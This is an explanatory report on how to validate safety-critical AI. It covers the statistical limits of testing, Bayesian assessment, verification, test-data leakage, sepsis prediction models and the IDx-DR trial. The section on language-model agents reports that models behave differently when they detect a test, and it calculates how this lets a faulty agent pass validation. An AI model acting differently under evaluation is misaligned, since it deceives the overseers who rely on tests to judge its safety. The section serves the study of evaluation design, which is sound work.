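The calculation assumes that each demand is an independent trial. If a hospital tests 300 scans from 60 patients, five from each, a system that reads one of a patient's scans correctly will probably read the other four correctly too. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of scans by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of scans per patient and *r* is the correlation between results for the same patient. With a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so the 300 scans count as about 100 independent trials. If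 the system reads every scan correctly, the test shows only that it fails on fewer than 3%. Three thousand hours on a reactor with the same feed and the same weather may likewise count as only a few dozen independent trials.

The demands must also resemble those the system will meet in use. A test without failures on 299 large tumours supports a claim only about large tumours. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the reliability of an operating system differs greatly from one site to another, and that nobody knows how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another. A hospital can weight the test cases to match its own mix of patients, but only if the test includes enough cases of each kind.

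### Why testing cannot establish very low failure rates

Some industries ask for failure rates far below 10⁻⁷ per hour. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system whose chance of failing during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. A system that just meets this target fails once in 10 billion hours on average, so testers would have to run one copy for about 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years, to see a single failure.

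Butler and Finelli also examined ways to avoid such long tests. One is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. In an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

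Progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one. To be confident that it has not, the tester again has to run the program for a long time without a failure.

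Another way is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and take the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that they failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every team to handle. Measuring how often the versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of one very reliable program. Three neural networks trained on the same scans would probably share even more of their mistakes.

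Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an assessor should believe about a program that has not yet failed. If the assessor starts with no opinion and the program has run for *t*₀ hours, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*). A controller that has worked for a year therefore has an even chance of working for another year, and a 9% chance of working for another ten. Before giving a program an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, the assessor would have to watch it run that long without failing or start with strong evidence of another kind.

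These arguments are more than 30 years old, and computers have become much faster. In a retrospective newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation now allows much longer tests. What the tests can show is then limited by how far the assessor can trust the simulator and the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether each answer was right. If an oracle mislabels one answer in 10,000, a million simulated demands can't show that a system fails less than once in a million. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the claim that they had set a single numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can afford.

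According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Some engineers conclude that assessors should ask for good development practice and disregard reliability figures. Littlewood and Strigini reply that nobody can tell which practices deserve trust without looking at how often the resulting systems fail, and that the industry has collected little hard evidence on this.

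### Starting from earlier evidence

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing begins, and Bayesian inference combines that knowledge with the test results. It starts with a *prior*, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. When a test produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, and an assessor can seldom justify that whole shape.

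*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some target. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the final claim.

Suppose the assessor has confidence *θ* that the system fails on at most a share *ε* of demands, and wants to show that it fails on fewer than *p*, a looser limit. After *n* demands without a failure, the least favourable prior puts the probability *θ* at exactly *ε*, the worst rate the belief allows. It puts the rest just above *p*, where an unacceptable system has its best chance of a clean run. The assessor can then claim *p* with a confidence of at least

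*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ ÷ [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

For example, let the target *ε* be 1 failure in 10,000 demands and the claim *p* be 1 in 1,000. The table shows how many demands without a failure the assessor needs to reach 95%.

| Confidence in the target before testing | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| Zero-failure bound, which uses no prior | 2,995 |

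Good earlier evidence can shorten the test by almost three-quarters, while weak evidence makes it slightly longer than the zero-failure bound. The 95% in the zero-failure bound is the chance that the test would have exposed a bad system, whereas the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this system is good, given the assessor's beliefs.

The assessor has to be able to justify the 80%. Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that a development method will succeed again as (*k* + 1) ÷ (*k* + 2), if it has succeeded on all of *k* similar projects and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it. Three successes would give 80% and eight would give 90%. But "success" means that each earlier system met the target of 1 failure in 10,000, and showing that by testing would have taken about 30,000 demands without a failure per system. Evidence from simple, conventional parts is easier to obtain. Zhao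 and colleagues suggest that confidence in an automated vehicle could rest on a safety subsystem that only has to stop the vehicle and perhaps needs no machine learning.

A failure increases the amount of testing needed by more here than under the simple bound. Suppose the assessor in the example has 80% confidence beforehand and is sure that the system's failure rate is at least one in a million demands. After a single failure, the number of demands needed for 95% confidence rises from 1,731 to about 8,500. A system that hardly ever fails would be unlikely to produce one failure, so the failure counts heavily against the assessor's belief that the system is that reliable.

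Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They derive the worst-case probability that software will handle its next *m* demands without failing, and warn that the most cautious prior for one claim may not be the most cautious for another.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies the method to a machine-learning classifier that monitors an automated vehicle and decides whether to intervene. The classifier can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, but the log may record only that a failure occurred, not which kind. This missing detail makes no difference if there are no failures. In one example, the classifier fails once after 900 billion correct decisions. An assessor who knows the type of failure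 then needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, roughly 1,000 times as many as one who ignores the type.

In another version of the example, the assessor cannot rule out that a good classifier never misses a danger. A single missed danger then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and further testing cannot restore it. The targets in these examples are illustrative and far stricter than a hospital would set, but the lesson also applies to the imaging system. Its log should record missed cancers and needless referrals separately, and the assessor needs evidence on how low each rate can realistically go.

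The same paper shows that if the assessor has any doubt that failures are independent, worst-case confidence rises with the length of a failure-free run at first, then eventually falls towards zero. This is because an unreliable system whose failures cluster can also run for long periods without failing. The results hold only between significant updates to the software or changes in its surroundings, unless the assessor uses a more general model.

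### What formal verification can prove

Testing checks one input at a time, while *formal verification* proves mathematically that a statement holds for every input in a region, such as "for all temperatures between 60 and 90 °C, the valve command stays within set limits". Where such a proof is possible, it replaces testing for that property.

A verification tool for neural networks calculates the range of values that each neuron can take and passes these ranges forward through the layers. The ranges never leave out a possible value, but they are often too wide. Suppose two neurons each copy the same input, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second. The output is always 0, but a tool that tracks the neurons separately can only bound it between −1 and 1. Splitting the input range in half and analysing each half narrows this to between −0.5 and 0.5. Better tools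 track how neurons are related and need fewer splits, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

In 2025 and 2026, what verification tools could prove still depended largely on the size of the network and of the input region. For a network with a handful of inputs and a few hundred neurons, tools can often prove properties over large parts of the operating range. One standard test problem is a set of collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with five inputs and 300 neurons. For some image classifiers with millions of weights, tools can prove *local robustness*, which means that changing the pixels of one particular image by less than a stated amount will not alter the answer. Large language models have billions of weights, and tools cannot yet produce useful proofs about the behaviour of a whole model.

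A small reactor controller is a good candidate for formal proof. Its developer might prove that the cooling valve is at least half open whenever the measured temperature is above 80 °C. Littlewood and Strigini warn that proofs can contain errors, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its environment rather than to the real thing. A proof about the controller does not cover a thermometer that reads ten degrees too low or a cooling jacket full of scale.

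The imaging system gains much less from proof. A proof of local robustness covers one scan and its near copies, but does not cover the next patient's scan. If the system has misread the scan, the proof shows only that it will misread the near copies too. The hospital wants the system never to clear a scan with a visible tumour, but nobody can define a tumour in terms of pixels precisely enough to prove that.

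### Agents built on language models

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, for example by querying a plant database and then sending commands. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions. An agent that mishandles a pump failure one time in 20 will pass a single test of that scenario 95% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that it errs in fewer than 1% of runs, the tester needs 299 clean runs of the scenario, and 100 scenarios need 29,900. These runs measure how consistently the agent handles known situations, but not how it handles situations the tester never thought of.

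Some models also behave differently when their input looks like a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models have become better at telling tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable. The zero-failure bound assumes that the system fails equally often in tests and in real use. Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 100 real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects 90% of the tester's tasks. It then fails on 1 in 1,000 test tasks and has a 74% chance of passing the 299-demand test, although that test should stop a system with its real failure rate 95% of the time. Adding more tasks of the same kind would only give a more precise estimate of its failure rate in tests, which is a tenth of its rate in real use.

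Replaying real requests, or running the agent on live data while its outputs have no effect, can make a test harder for the agent to detect. Even then, an agent that sends a command and sees no response from the plant may infer that it is being tested. An operator who cannot rule out that the agent behaves differently during tests should give little weight to a clean test record and rely more on limits outside the model.

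### When validation is the easier part

The evidence that validation takes more work than development is mainly arithmetic and engineers' judgement, and there is little data on how cost or staff time is split between the two. Adelard expects AI systems to take longer to develop than conventional ones because each change requires more retesting. The comparison depends on what counts as the start of development. A company that adapts an existing image model may finish development in weeks, while one that has to collect and label its own training data may take years.

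Validation is easier if the system has few possible inputs. A controller that reads three sensors, each rounded to 100 levels, has a million possible inputs. If its output doesn't depend on earlier readings, a computer can test all of them in minutes. The engineers still need a rule that defines which outputs are safe, and the test doesn't cover faulty sensors. A trained model that reads five sensors, each with 1,000 levels, has a thousand trillion possible inputs, and testing them all at a million per second would take more than 30 years.

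Testing also takes less time if the system makes decisions rarely in use but can run quickly in a test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing to reach their one-in-a-billion target, while one that receives an input once a day needs 1.32 years. They caution that systems with less frequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that someone has to determine whether each answer is right.

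Some kinds of output are easy to check. An AI that plans the order of batches may search through millions of possibilities, but a short conventional program can check whether the finished plan breaks a safety rule. Engineers can then concentrate on validating that program. For other systems, the correct answers become available during operation. If a model forecasts the reactor's temperature ten minutes ahead, and does so every ten minutes, engineers can compare 52,560 forecasts a year with the measured temperatures, although neighbouring forecasts are far from independent.

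A lower reliability target takes less testing to verify. If a wrong forecast only wastes some raw material, the plant may accept one error in 20, and 59 trials without an error would be enough. A lower target can also be acceptable where the present process is poor. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that a moderately dependable robot could reduce the risk.

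Developers can create some of these conditions. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that formal verification is feasible only if engineers design the system for it, and reliability analysis only if few components interact and their interactions are simple. For the reactor, that favours a small network with few inputs and a separate conventional trip, even if a larger network would control the temperature slightly better.

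## Building the test data and the reference answers

A hospital may learn little from testing software on hundreds of cancer scans if the developer has already trained the software on some of them or if others carry the wrong diagnosis. PIC/S wrote draft Annex 22 for drug factories, but its rules on test data suit hospitals and reactors almost as well. Under these rules, a team describes the inputs, divides them into groups, collects enough examples of each, establishes the correct answers, restricts access to the data and records every use.

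### Describing the inputs and dividing them into groups

The team lists the inputs the system will receive in its intended use, including faulty and biased ones. For the imaging system, these would include scans from every scanner model, scans of patients who moved, and scans filed under the wrong name. The draft suggests dividing the inputs by decision (accept or reject), site or equipment, characteristics of the material, and type and severity of defect. In a hospital, the last two might be the patient's age and the size of the tumour. A reactor team might divide its data by supplier, season, batch stage and fault type.

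Testing every combination of characteristics can leave too few cases in each. Five scanner models, four age bands and three tumour sizes make 60 combinations, so a test with 1,000 cancers would have an average of about 17 for each. It is more practical to test each characteristic separately and add only the combinations that the hazard analysis identifies, such as small tumours on the oldest scanner.

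A random sample contains few rare cases, such as cancers in patients with metal implants, so the team has to look for more, perhaps in other hospitals' archives. Adelard allows test data to have a different mix from the training data so that it represents the items of concern. The team then weights each group's results by the group's real share of patients to calculate an overall figure.

The results below are invented. To pass, the imaging system must clear fewer than 12% of all cancers and fewer than 15% of those in each group, and the whole confidence interval must fall below each limit.

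| Group | Cancers tested | Cancers the software clears | Share cleared (95% confidence interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 86 | 8.6% (7.0% to 10.5%) | Passes |
| Over 80, no implants | 80 | 20 | 25% (16.8% to 35.5%) | Fails |
| Implants, any age | 40 | 4 | 10% (4.0% to 23.1%) | Not proven |
| Everyone else | 880 | 62 | 7.0% (5.5% to 8.9%) | Passes |

The system passes overall, although it clears a quarter of the patients over 80 who have cancer. The developer has to fix this problem or exclude that group from the intended use. The result for patients with implants looks acceptable, but 40 cancers are too few to rule out that the system clears 23% of cancers in this group. If it kept clearing 10%, the team would need about 200 such cancers to bring the upper confidence limit below 15%. Even with 200, a system with a true rate of 10% would pass only slightly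 more than half the time.

Easy cases can also hide a weakness in the group that matters most. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested software from Epic Systems, a supplier of hospital record systems, that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software scored 198,494 hospital visits without clinicians seeing the results. Its accuracy was measured by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that it gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect sorting gives 1. On one definition of sepsis, the AUC was 0.85 overall but only 0.69 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up 3,020 of the 3,881 cases. The overall figure was probably higher because it included 135,163 people who went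 home from the emergency department, only six of whom had sepsis.

### Leakage between training and test data

*Leakage* occurs when a model gains information during development that it won't have about new cases. Suppose a team splits a pool of scans at random, and 400 of the 1,000 test cancers belong to patients whose other scans were used for training. The software may have learned to link a patient's old scar with the tumour beside it. If it clears 1% of those 400 cancers and 15% of the other 600, it clears 94 in all, or 9.4%, with an interval of 7.7% to 11.4%. It meets the 12% limit, yet among new patients who have cancer, it would wrongly clear 15%. The team can prevent this by keeping all of each patient's scans in either the training set or the test set.

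The PIC/S draft applies the same rule to physical objects, barring those used in training from the final test unless their features are independent. For example, if a factory photographs a cracked vial from six sides and trains a model on five of the pictures, the sixth tests only whether the model can recognize a crack it was trained on.

Reactor temperatures a minute apart are nearly identical, so a model trained on the even minutes of a batch will do well on the odd ones, even if it would do poorly on a new batch. Engineers should therefore put each batch entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Batches from one delivery of raw material may share its impurities, so keeping all the batches from a delivery in the same set is safer still.

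The answer can also leak into the inputs. Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, which may have contributed to its poor results, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders partly repeats what the doctors already think.

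Researchers can check for this by counting only the scores from before doctors acted. When Dutta and colleagues tested Epic's second model this way, leaving out scores after the first antibiotic order made no difference on the Sepsis-3 definition. Leaving out scores after the first order for lactic acid, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. This may be because the patients who remained were harder to tell apart. But a system that must act before any doctor sees the patient would have no such orders to draw on, so its developer should test it without them.

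### Locking the data away

PIC/S allows a team to keep test data independent either by collecting it after training has finished or by splitting it from the full pool before training starts. Collecting it afterwards is slower but safer, because the scans weren't available during training, though the team still has to remove returning patients.

If the team splits one pool of data into training and test sets, the people who develop the model must never have had access to the test set. Access controls protect the test set, an audit trail logs each access and change, and nobody keeps a copy elsewhere. Staff who have seen the test data do not help train that model. If the organisation is too small to keep them off that work, they may do it only alongside a colleague who hasn't seen the data.

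The team also fixes any pre-processing in advance, such as adjusting the brightness of scans, and explains why it matches real use.

The draft requires a record of which data the team used for testing, when, and how many times. The count matters because the best score from repeated tests is partly luck. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the same 300 cancers, and each version truly catches 85%. If their errors are unrelated, the highest score will be about 89%. Real versions share many errors, so the gain would be smaller, but it grows with every attempt. The draft doesn't limit the number of uses. A hospital could set its own limit, or divide its scans into several sealed sets and open a new one for each attempt, provided each set is large enough for the whole test.

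### Shortcuts that a locked test cannot reveal

*Shortcut learning* means that a model relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in its data, such as the hospital's name on an image in the earlier example. Suppose a developer's pool contains 900 cancers and 100 healthy scans from a cancer centre, and 100 cancers and 900 healthy scans from a screening clinic. A model that only recognises the cancer centre's scanner, and calls every scan from it suspicious, would have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It would score about the same on test scans from that pool, even if nobody had seen them before the test, but it would miss every cancer at the clinic.

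The team can expose this shortcut by scoring the model separately on each hospital's scans, as long as each hospital supplies both cancers and healthy scans. It can also cover the suspect part of the image and see whether the model's answers change, or test the model at a hospital that supplied no training data. Heat maps may reveal a shortcut that depends on a printed label, but they are less useful if the model has learned the overall graininess of one scanner's images.

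Searching for rare cases can itself create a shortcut. If the team borrows another hospital's scans of cancers in patients with implants, it should also borrow healthy scans from that hospital. Otherwise, the AI could score well by recognizing which hospital a scan came from. Similarly, if every recorded loss of cooling in a reactor happened in summer, a fault detector may have learned to respond to warm cooling water.

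### Establishing the right answers

The *reference standard* is the best available way of establishing the right answer, and its own errors limit what a test can prove. Suppose 2% of the reference answers for 10,000 scans are wrong. A perfect system will disagree with those 200 answers and appear to err in 2% of cases. A system that errs once in 1,000 cases, independently of the reference's mistakes, will appear to err in about 2.1%. Testers could tell the two systems apart only if they knew the reference's error rate to within a small fraction of a percentage point. They therefore cannot show an error rate of 0.1% with these answers, even if they add more scans.

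The effect on sensitivity can be much larger when the disease is rare. If 200 of the 10,000 patients have cancer and the reference wrongly labels 1% of the healthy patients as having it, that adds 98 false cancers. A perfect system would classify those 98 patients as healthy, so it would appear to miss about a third of the 298 labelled cancers. Cancers missing from the reference can make the system look better than it is. If the reference and the system both miss the same 20 cancers, the system can score 100% while catching only 90%. This is a particular risk when the same doctors labelled the training and test scans.

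The team should recheck the cases where the software and the reference disagree, and a random sample of those where they agree. Rechecking only the disagreements corrects some errors, but it misses those that the software and the reference share, and it can only raise the software's score.

PIC/S calls for a labelling process with "a very high degree of correctness" and suggests using several independent experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests. An expert panel is quick and can work on old scans. If three doctors each misread 2% of scans and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong on about 0.12%. But if all three misread the same 1% of scans, the majority is wrong on at least 1%.

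Laboratory tests are more reliable. A biopsy usually shows whether the sampled tissue is cancerous, but doctors take biopsies only from patients with suspicious findings, so there are no results for patients whom everyone considered healthy. A factory, by contrast, can cut open a random sample of the vials that the model accepted.

Long follow-up finds cancers that everyone missed at the time. But it takes years, some patients move away, and a cancer that appears after 18 months may not have been visible on the original scan. A hospital can use biopsies for patients with suspicious scans and two years of follow-up for the rest. When a cleared patient later develops cancer, a panel reviews the first scan, mixed with scans of healthy patients, to judge whether the tumour was visible. Archived scans with known outcomes avoid the wait, although they may come from older scanners.

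Experts disagree about how to define some conditions. Dutta and colleagues scored the same model on the same hospital visits against three established definitions of sepsis. The definitions produced 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases, and the model's AUC was 0.94, 0.85 and 0.89 respectively. A developer could honestly quote any of these figures, so the test plan has to fix the definition in advance and explain why it suits the decision the AI will make.

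### Performance at new hospitals

The best-known failure at a new site also involved Epic's first sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports an AUC of 0.63, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in the developer's documentation and related reports. According to NHLBI, a US government health institute, the model missed 67% of patients with sepsis (1,709 people) while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients.

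The definition of sepsis may explain part of the gap. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but relied on billing codes to identify sepsis. In the work by Dutta and colleagues, changing the definition moved the AUC by up to 0.09, whereas in Michigan the AUC fell by between 0.13 and 0.20. The two studies used different models and definitions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the definition was not the only cause. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUCs for the first model also varied widely elsewhere, from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

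Epic's second model did better in a 2026 study, also led by Wong, of 227,091 visits at four health systems, each of which had tuned the model on its own past patients. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to or above the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had found, so performance does not always fall at new sites. But the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer than 60%. At Michigan's own threshold, about seven in eight of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. Local tuning also gives each hospital a different model, and each model needs its own test.

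The same study shows how much an exclusion can matter. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model gives no usable warning for them, it catches 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of all cases. The exclusion may be fair for measuring how well the model predicts sepsis, but a hospital that relied on the software alone would still have to treat those patients.

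### What evidence authorised devices have had

Public records often don't show that an authorised device has passed tests on a wide range of patients, though a hospital may assume it has. In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) examined the FDA's public information on 903 devices. The records reported a clinical performance study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and were unclear for the rest. Of the 505 studies, 41 were prospective without randomisation and 12 were randomised, while about half the records did not give the design. Only 29% gave any results by sex and 23% by age.

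A later study, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026), linked 34 devices to registered trials. Nine of those trials reported any subgroup analysis, and three had a main outcome that mattered directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The true number of trials may be higher, because the researchers found them through trial numbers in FDA summaries. They also accept that missing public evidence does not prove poor oversight, since the FDA sees information it does not publish. But a hospital can't check unpublished evidence, so it should ask the manufacturer for results in patients like its own.

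It is harder to establish whether thin evidence leads to more failures. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices had a total of 182 recalls, 43% of which came within a year of clearance. Devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of being recalled (interval 1.6 to 4.7).

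Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, also found a large difference at first. Manufacturers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated that a typical device's chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges overlapped heavily. Devices that combined software with hardware were much more likely to be recalled than software alone. A recall also requires someone to notice the fault, so a device that misses cancers may never appear in these figures. The studies support a link between missing evidence and recalls, but do not show how many recalls better testing would have prevented.

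### Where data on rare plant faults can come from

A plant can look for rare faults in its incident records, inject them, or simulate them. Incident records show how real faults appear on real sensors, including the confusing order in which alarms arrive, but such records are scarce. If a company finds 12 losses of cooling in its archives and the AI detects all 12, the zero-failure bound shows only that it misses fewer than 22%. Engineers also have to work out afterwards when each fault began, so the reference answer may be off by several minutes.

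Replaying recorded incidents can test a fault detector but not a controller, because the recordings can't show whether the AI's own actions would have worked. The temperatures in an old reactor log reflect what the operator did at the time. If the controller would have opened the valve two minutes earlier, the log doesn't show how the reactor would have responded.

When engineers inject a fault on purpose, they know what failed and when, so the reference answer is nearly perfect. They can repeat the same fault at hundreds of different moments in a batch. These tests support claims about the faults on the team's list, but not about faults that nobody thought of or how often any fault occurs. Some faults are too dangerous to create. Engineers can instead cut the cooling to a vessel of warm water, but water does not release heat as the reaction does.

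Simulation can cover the dangerous cases, and Adelard counts it as a form of testing, whether the plant is fully virtual or combined with real equipment. Its results depend on the simulator's equations, which may leave out effects such as scale buildup in the cooling jacket. Leakage can also occur if a controller is tested in the same simulator it learned in, because it may rely on that simulator's quirks, and then its test score will be too high. PIC/S advises against generated test data and requires full justification for any use. A drug factory could reasonably justify using it on the grounds that it cannot cause a real runaway reaction to obtain data.

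The sources are most useful together. Engineers can first check whether the simulator reproduces the 12 recorded incidents and the injected faults without being adjusted to fit them. They can then vary the feed, weather and timing around those cases. The maintenance records for pumps and sensors show how often each fault occurs, which the team needs to know to convert the share of faults missed into a yearly rate of missed faults.

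## Clinical trials of systems that decide without a clinician

Developers of clinical AI can run a sequence of studies, each closer to real use and usually more expensive than the last, to learn whether nurses will take usable pictures and what happens to patients after the software clears them. Even well-built test data cannot show either of these things.

### From stored scans to patient outcomes

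A *retrospective test* runs the system on archived cases with known answers. It is fast and puts no patient at risk, but it covers only the images somebody chose to keep.

In a *silent trial*, the system runs on live data, but its outputs don't affect care. The hospital sees how the software performs with current scanners and patients, how often it abstains, and whether any scans fail to reach it. Patients receive their ordinary care, so the only reference answers are those that this care produces.

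In a *prospective accuracy study*, researchers recruit patients in advance, run the system where it will be used, and give every participant the reference test whatever the AI decides. Sending the reference results to a doctor also protects patients the system wrongly clears. The study measures sensitivity and specificity well but cannot show whether patients end up healthier.

Only a *randomised trial with patient outcomes* can show that directly. Researchers randomly choose which patients or clinics get the new process, then compare what happens to the two groups. The comparison includes effects that accuracy figures don't measure, such as shorter waits or patients ignoring symptoms because a machine gave them a reassuring result. Serious outcomes are rare, so these trials must be large. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to compare interval cancers.

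A regulator can reasonably accept an accuracy study alone if earlier trials have shown that finding the disease early helps patients, the AI finds the same kind of disease that those trials treated, and a patient it wrongly clears will soon have another chance to be diagnosed. Software that finds many more tiny tumours than doctors do would fail the second condition, since some of those tumours might never have caused harm.

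### The trial of IDx-DR

IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph both eyes and, without a doctor interpreting the images, the software reports whether the patient has more than mild disease.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider-field stereoscopic pictures with a different camera and scanned the retina's thickness. Three readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded the pictures by majority vote without seeing the software's result. The developer paid for the trial, but a contractor locked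 the software beforehand and withheld the results from the company until the data were final.

The analysis included 819 participants, of whom 198 had more than mild disease. The software detected 173 of these cases and missed 25. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 participants. After a planned statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%. The software produced a result for 96.1% of patients with a reference grade.

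The trial had two goals for sensitivity. Its formal test was designed to reject a sensitivity below 75%, while the researchers hoped for 85% when they planned the trial's size. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%. All of it lies above 75%, so the system passed the formal test. The estimate also exceeds 85%, but part of the interval lies below that figure, so the trial did not show with the usual confidence that the true sensitivity exceeds 85%.

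The trial's abstract nevertheless calls 85% a superiority endpoint that the system exceeded. The FDA's summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, calls it a performance threshold. Specificity does not have this problem, because its interval (88.3% to 92.7%) lies above both the 77.5% used in the formal test and the hoped-for 82.5%.

A hospital that required the whole interval to lie above 85% would therefore have rejected IDx-DR. With the same estimate of 87.2%, the trial would have needed nearly 900 patients with the disease, instead of 198, to meet that rule.

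The main analysis left out 73 participants who had completed the procedures. Forty of them had no reference grade. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if the software had been wrong about all 40, sensitivity would have been 80.7%, with an interval from 76.7% to 84.2%, which still passes the 75% test. The software gave no result for the other 33, and 10 of those had the disease. Under the instructions, clinics should retest or refer such patients, so a missing result is not treated as a negative one.

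Of the 581 people the software cleared, 25, or about 4%, had disease that it should have reported. Nearly all of these 25 had moderate disease that did not yet threaten their sight. On the photographic reference standard, the software caught 37 of the 38 patients whose disease threatened their sight, including all 16 with the most advanced form.

An almost identical version had detected 97% of cases in a laboratory test on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues attributed the ten-point drop partly to the new operators' pictures and partly to a stricter reference. In the laboratory, experts had graded the same images that the software saw, so damage outside the frame could not count as a miss. In the trial, the reference pictures covered more than twice as much of the retina. A developer that relied only on the laboratory test would have claimed that the software missed 3% of cases, when the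 better estimate was 13%.

### Why the FDA accepted these results

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018 without a trial of patient outcomes. There was already good evidence that early detection of retinopathy saves sight. The agency reasoned that the disease progresses slowly, so a later screening could catch what an earlier one missed, and that patients should still see an eye specialist as usual.

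The last point is the weakest. Abràmoff and colleagues justify the system by noting that fewer than half of people with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should. The system is meant to reach people who skip these exams, but they are also the least likely to return for the second screening that makes a missed case tolerable. A clinic that uses the system needs to send reminders and count how many patients return.

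The FDA's special controls for this type of device made several features of the trial mandatory for later developers. They must test under the expected conditions of use, measure how results vary with the operator and the camera, and report confidence intervals. If they treat several images from one patient as independent, they must justify it.

Similar systems have followed. According to Innolitics, EyeArt's prospective trial had 655 participants. Innolitics' *AEYE-DS* describes a study of 531 people in which the system achieved 93.0% sensitivity against a goal of 82%, and 91.4% specificity against a goal of 87%. The sensitivity goal was three percentage points below the figure the FDA had used for IDx-DR, although the two systems do much the same job.

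The agency has accepted less evidence for an update. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* shows that the new version gained clearance in 2022 with a sensitivity of 87.7% in a retrospective study of data from the original trial. Reusing the data is sensible for a small change, because the reference answers are excellent and a new trial would take a long time. But scores on any test set become less trustworthy each time a developer reuses it.

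### What happened in later use

*Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's claim that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system, and reports that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. Results elsewhere have varied. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* cites a Dutch study in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91%, depending on the grading standard.

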